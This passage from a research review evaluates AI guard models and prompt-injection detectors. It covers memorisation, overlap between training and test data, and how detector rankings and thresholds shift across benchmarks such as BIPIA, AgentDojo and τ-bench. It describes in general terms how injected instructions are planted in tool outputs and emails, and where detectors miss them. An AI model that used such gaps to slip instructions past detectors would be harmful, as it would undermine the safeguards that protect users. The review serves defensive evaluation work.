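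PolicyGuard-4B had the best score on the benchmark closest to its training and the worst on ATBench, although both consist of agent logs. The F1 scores in the sixties don't alone show that a model can tell safe logs from unsafe ones, because a model that flags everything gets 67 if half of the items in a benchmark are unsafe.

Pham and colleagues built their own guard, UniGuard-0.6B, by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard-0.6B on their dataset of safety cases in several formats. Qwen3Guard-0.6B scored 9.8, 4.3 and 56.7 on the three benchmarks. During training, an extra penalty pushed the model to represent different versions of the same case in similar ways. Without this penalty, the fine-tuned model scored 42.6, 37.6 and 64.4, lower than UniGuard-0.6B but higher than Qwen3Guard-0.6B. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard-0.6B did about as well as Qwen3Guard-0.6B. Fine-tuning can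 therefore make a guard more general if the training data varies in the right way.

In another experiment, the team added training data based on policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set. Scores rose by 5.5 points on PolicyGuardBench, but by only 0.1 on ATBench and 0.4 on DynaBench. If the team had tested only on PolicyGuardBench, the gain would have looked like a general improvement in following policies.

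Developers rarely test guard models on unfamiliar policies. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), they typically train and test guards for harmful images under a single fixed policy. The paper proposes training on one policy and testing on others.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, went further by inventing policies that no model could have seen. They wrote 1,000 conversations and gave each one three policies of increasing difficulty. The first contains independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third keeps the structure of the second but expresses it in fictional concepts that the policy itself defines. Among the ten general models and five guards that accept custom policies they tested, GPT-5.5 did best. It identified the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at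 the third.

The last step comes closest to isolating unfamiliarity because the conversations and the structure of the rules stay the same, although the model also has to learn the new terms. The measure is strict because the policies average about 21 rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, the three results would correspond to about 97%, 95% and 91% accuracy on individual rules. GPT-5.5 isn't a fine-tuned guard, so narrow guard training can't be the only reason models struggle with unfamiliar policies.

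### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme drop. Protectai-v2, a widely used detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on one dataset and 0.000 on another, which they interpret as evidence of memorisation.

The 50 items in the first dataset are safe prompts, prompt injections and jailbreaks. The team had a language model write them and acknowledges that the model may have reproduced publicly known attacks. The second dataset, JBB-Behaviors, has 100 harmful requests and 100 safe ones from the public benchmark JailbreakBench.

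A simpler explanation is that the second dataset tests a different skill. Protectai-v2 detects prompt injections, but the harmful requests in JailbreakBench are plain ones, such as a request for a defamatory article about a president. They contain no injected instructions, so an injection detector should pass them. Protectai-v2 caught none of them and flagged 1% of the safe requests, which is what we would expect from a detector that works as intended and has memorised nothing.

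The paper also mislabels the 0.000 as the highest F1 at any threshold. On this evenly split dataset, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so the zero must come from a single fixed threshold. The detector's AUROC was 0.600, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.68, so it ranked harmful requests slightly above safe ones.

Neves and colleagues' own detector reached an F1 of 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, only about 0.05 more than flagging everything would score. It also flagged 53% of the safe requests. To test for memorisation, they would need new injections that don't resemble published ones. If protectai-v2 caught those, the zero would reflect a mismatch between the detector and the test. If it missed them but still caught published injections of the same kinds, memorisation would be a much better explanation.

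### Looking for overlap in the training data

Developers who have the training data can look for memorisation more directly. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their company's small Russian and English guard with 34 others and searched its training data for test items. At least 27% of a Russian prompt-injection test and 21% of the Aegis prompts overlapped with the training data.

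The true overlap could be higher, because the search compared only texts in the same language. The team's Russian and English injection tests are translations of the same 4,417 items, so the search would miss a Russian training prompt whose English version is in the test. Unmatched items could also share scenarios with the training data but word them differently.

Oblakov and colleagues also flag Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 because its training data comes partly from Aegis and overlaps with the Aegis test set. It had the highest F1 on the Aegis prompts among the 15 guards they compared in detail, at 0.87, but several others scored 0.86.

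Outsiders can't run the same check on every guard. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers prompts, model reasoning and answers, found that YuFeng-XGuard-8B consistently beat Qwen3Guard-8B on reasoning and final answers, although both build on the same base model. The paper suggests that more training data may be the reason. But a larger training set can also contain more material like the test, and Qwen3Guard's training data is not public.

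To test how much overlap raised a guard's score, a developer can retrain the guard without the overlapping material and run the same benchmarks again. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents whose training data included tools similar to those in its benchmarks. The developers removed every first-stage fine-tuning example that contained a tool with a similarity above 0.90 to a benchmark tool, then retrained the guard. The retrained guard did not do systematically worse, so similar tools were probably not the main reason for the original scores. The user instructions overlapped much less to begin with, and at least 99.7% of the test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more.

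## Whether the split changes which detector looks best

A company choosing between detectors needs their ranking more than their exact scores. If a harder test lowered every detector's score by 8 points, the company would have to expect more mistakes, but it would still pick the same detector. If the harder test ranked a different detector first, the company would have picked the wrong one by relying on the easier test.

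Rankings can generalize better than scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicts its error rate on other image tasks, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on those tasks.

### Image classifiers that kept their order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They took images from the same sources as the original builders and followed the same labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Of the 15 models in their summary, none moved more than three places. On CIFAR-10, the old and new accuracies were close to a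 straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

A model with 90% on the old test would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%, so the better model's lead grows from 5 points to about 8.5. The newest models didn't lose the most accuracy, although they should have if years of tuning to the old test had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their new photographs, the accuracies matched the original ImageNet results almost exactly.

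In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found the same regularity in other settings. They measured it with R², which is 1 if accuracy under familiar conditions perfectly predicts accuracy under new ones. After they stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, R² was 0.997 for another remake of CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years.

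The main exception was the WILDS tumour dataset, where the test images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. One possible reason is that the new hospital's images are patches cut from only ten slides. To test the effect of this repetition, Miller and colleagues made test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a small number of CIFAR-10 pictures. R² rose from 0.66 with very few originals to 0.94 with many. Repetition in the training data mattered much less. A safety benchmark with thousands of rows from a few dozen scenarios could therefore rank detectors unreliably even if none of them had trained on similar data.

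### Photographs taken in bursts

Miller and colleagues also came close to comparing a random split with a scenario split. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, so a single animal's visit can produce several nearly identical pictures. An early version of the WILDS animal dataset divided each training camera's photographs at random, which put pictures from the same burst on both sides of the split. A later version divided them by date. Both versions also had a separate test on new cameras.

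With the split by date, scores on familiar cameras predicted scores on new ones fairly well (R² was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch). The relationship was far weaker with the random split, where the pretrained models all scored high on familiar cameras but varied widely on new ones. Image size, learning rates and label cleaning also differed between the two experiments, though Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the difference in results.

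Leakage seems to be able to hide the order of detectors without favouring any of them, because it pushes every score towards the maximum and the small differences that remain mean little. Fomin's four probes had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999 under cross-validation, and the one that came last rose to second when he held out whole datasets. Leakage can also favour one detector directly. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping each MSSBench photograph on one side of the split reversed the order of two detectors.

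### When more training helps one score and hurts the other

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, went back to the tumour images and found that accuracy on familiar hospitals could rise while accuracy on a new one fell. They took ten pretrained networks, retrained the last layer of each, and tested each network after one to ten passes through the data. Nearly every network had a range in which further training produced this pattern. They also found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

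Earlier researchers could easily have missed this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, it disappeared, because differences between the networks hid the pattern within each one.

Teney and colleagues attribute the pattern to features that predict the label in one dataset but mislead in another. Suppose the training photographs mostly show one animal on snow and a second on grass, and the new photographs mostly show the reverse. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on familiar photographs and the worse it does on new ones. They prove that this can happen even in linear regression, where adding one such feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on new data. They expect the order of the models to survive small changes in the data and to break down as the changes get larger.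 Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data.

For a guard model, a dataset's style could play the role of the background. If so, a developer who keeps the version that scores best on held-out scenarios from the training sources could discard the version that would do best on a new source.

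Within each comparison in the image studies, nearly all the models had trained on the same task data, so any resemblance between that data and the test helped all of them. Released detectors have trained on different data, so a benchmark may resemble one detector's training data much more than another's.

### Fifteen detectors, three benchmarks

Liu tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo simulates an assistant with tools for office work, travel, banking and team chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from a fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names.

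Liu labelled the tool outputs by running the tool calls that solve each task twice, once in a clean environment and once with planted instructions. An output counted as injected if it differed between the two runs. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the planted text, but AgentDojo splits long text across lines, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless.

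The table shows seven of the detectors. The detection columns give the detection rate at 1% false positives on each benchmark, and the false-alarm columns give the false-alarm rate at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
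| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Protectai-v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

Liu compares the rankings with Kendall's τ (no relation to the benchmark's name). *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables, gives the formula as

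τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in a different order) / (all pairs)

Suppose one benchmark ranks three detectors A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The order differs for only one of the three pairs, B and C, so Kendall's τ is 1 − 2 × 1/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The 15 detectors make 105 pairs, and BIPIA and AgentDojo order 52 of them differently. The τ between these two benchmarks is therefore 0.01, about what shuffling the detectors would give. It is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. Without PIGuard, τ between BIPIA and AgentDojo would still be only 0.12, so PIGuard isn't the only cause of their poor match.

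These values are very uncertain. If two rankings of fifteen detectors were unrelated, τ would fall between about −0.38 and 0.38 in 95% of cases, so the 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks is compatible with either no relationship or a moderately strong one. Three of the detectors come from ProtectAI and three from Meta, so the fifteen may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The detection rates are also uncertain. When Liu tried a general-purpose language model as a detector, the 95% interval for its detection rate on AgentDojo ran from 27% to 75%, because the threshold depended on a few harmless outputs with high scores.

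Other researchers have found that small samples can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven language models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no more than random orderings would. Both papers rank the models that carry out tasks, not the detectors that screen their inputs.

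A company may care only about which detector comes first, and that was more stable across the two agent benchmarks. Horizon-Labs came first on both AgentDojo and τ-bench. A company that chose by BIPIA scores would instead pick PIGuard, which came seventh on τ-bench and thirteenth on AgentDojo, where its detection was 80 points lower than Horizon-Labs's.

Ranking detectors by false alarm rate gave a much more consistent order, with a rank correlation (τ) of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. The rates themselves still differed, with Prismor flagging 6.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. False alarm rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted the rates on either benchmark, since Protectai-v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails.

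### What PIGuard had trained on

PIGuard's developers publish its training data, so Liu could search it for benchmark text. The data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and coding answers), only some of which contain an attack. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half. Liu found that PIGuard's data contains exact copies of 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and none from its test half.

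PIGuard's 95.1% detection rate counts only attacks in the test half, so it is in effect the result of a scenario split with the attack text as the grouping key. Detection was 97.9% with both halves included, a gap of less than 3 points, but PIGuard caught 2.1% on AgentDojo. From the small gap alone, a developer might have concluded that the detector hardly depended on familiar attacks and would do well elsewhere. Holding out the attack texts left everything else about BIPIA the same, including the process that generated the attacks and the kinds of document around them.

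PIGuard's training data also contains about 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean coding answers, so the split by attack text still left some of the same surrounding text in both training and test data. This overlap probably doesn't explain most of the 95.1%, because Liu found no exact copies of the remaining documents, which include nearly all the tables.

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, every injected output has the same form, so Liu could compare attacks that were in the training data with attacks that weren't. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of the rest.

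Only nine attacks were unfamiliar. If Liu used all 62 attacks equally often, those nine appear in about 85 outputs, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 11 points either way. Familiar wording could still have helped by several points, or the nine unfamiliar attacks could have been easier to spot. But this comparison gives no evidence of a benefit close to the size of the difference between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

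### Shared wording and shared form

PIGuard, then, easily caught attacks in familiar surroundings even when their wording was new, but familiar wording gave it no visible advantage in new surroundings. Most grouping keys separate rows with similar wording and leave the form of the input the same on both sides of the split. Holding out a whole form, such as every email or every table, would be a more demanding test of a detector like this one.

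Form also affects false alarms. Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, leaving only the values and keeping the harmless content the same. PIGuard's false alarm rate at its default threshold then fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 74%.

The same explanation fits Horizon-Labs, which was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no benchmark text in the five of its training sources that contain such injections. But the explanation fits other detectors less well. Sheltron's developers also say they trained on agent-style inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections, while Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught 69.4%. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public data to audit, and they differ in size, age and design as well as in training data. Training the same detector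 on the same attacks in two different forms would be a cleaner test.

The benchmarks also define attacks differently. Some of BIPIA's inserted instructions are for harmless tasks unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, while the next-best detector caught 39%. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) leaves many of them out because a detector is arguably right to let them through. Part of PIGuard's lead on BIPIA may therefore come from having learned BIPIA's labelling rules. That wouldn't explain its failure on AgentDojo, where every attack is meant to make the agent act for the attacker.

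### Carrying a threshold to new data

A detector may need a new threshold even if it still ranks attacks above harmless text. Biswas set thresholds for three released detectors and a language model acting as a judge so that each flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then used the same thresholds on other data.

| Detector | New data | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
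| Protectai-v2 | Documents with instructions that change how a model answers | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Documents with scams or misinformation inserted | 0.894 | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Jailbreak prompts | 0.993 | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| Language model judge | Documents with instructions that change how a model answers | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |

Protectai-v2 ranked these attacks slightly below harmless documents, so no threshold would make it useful there. Prompt Guard 2 ranked jailbreaks almost perfectly but raised too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would remove many of them while missing few more jailbreaks. The judge flagged almost nothing, although its scores still separated most attacks from harmless documents. Biswas attributes the judge's misses entirely to its threshold, but an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't guarantee that a better threshold would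 keep false alarms at a rate the operator can accept.

### Are the misses confident?

A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about a tenth of the items it scores at 0.1 are attacks. Biswas found that the attacks these detectors missed had scores very close to zero on every dataset, and calls them confident misses. Such low scores are nearly guaranteed for the three released detectors, because an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and their thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028.

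The average score of all attacks is more informative. For the documents with scams or misinformation, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) gave the attacks an average score of 0.093, so at most 19% of them can have scored above the default threshold of 0.5. An operator using that threshold would miss at least 81% of these attacks, compared with 21.7% at Biswas's threshold of 0.004. The detector's ranking would be the same at both thresholds.

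A standard calibration check would not have revealed this. It averages the differences between the scores and the actual frequency of attacks across all items, and that average was only 0.062. But 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a detector that scored every document zero would catch nothing and still have an error of just 0.072.

### Setting thresholds on real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* tests whether thresholds set on curated prompts work on prompts from real users. It evaluates four detectors that use a language model's internal computations and one that measures how unusual the text is. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions that Fomin also used. On ToxicChat's real conversations, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20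 combinations of detector and language model exceeded 5%. Because the thresholds came from only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the rate above 5%, but rarely above about 9%.

For MTK and the probe, part of the problem resembles the one a random split creates. Both use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so they score new Dolly prompts as especially harmless. A threshold set on those new prompts is too low for prompts from other sources.

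Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The table shows results for the four internal detectors on Llama-2, with detection rates averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
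| MTK | 0.935 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |

MTK looks best with the Dolly thresholds, where it is 19 points ahead of GradSafe, but it is 13 points behind with the ToxicChat thresholds. The detectors and attacks are the same in both comparisons, but MTK raised three times as many false alarms on real users' prompts with the Dolly thresholds. The order didn't change on Llama-3.

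A new threshold can't always fix poor detection, even when a detector's AUROC is high. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one kind of jailbreak but caught only 0.2% of those prompts at the ToxicChat threshold. This is possible because AUROC depends on the whole ranking. If every attack scored above 92% of harmless prompts and below the other 8%, AUROC would be 0.92, yet a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks. A small change in the threshold can then have a large effect on detection. For the same kind of jailbreak on Llama-2, allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% raised detection from 11.4% to 100%.

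At a 1% false positive rate, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. On Llama-2, the probe caught 36.3% and MTK caught 12.5%, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.015.
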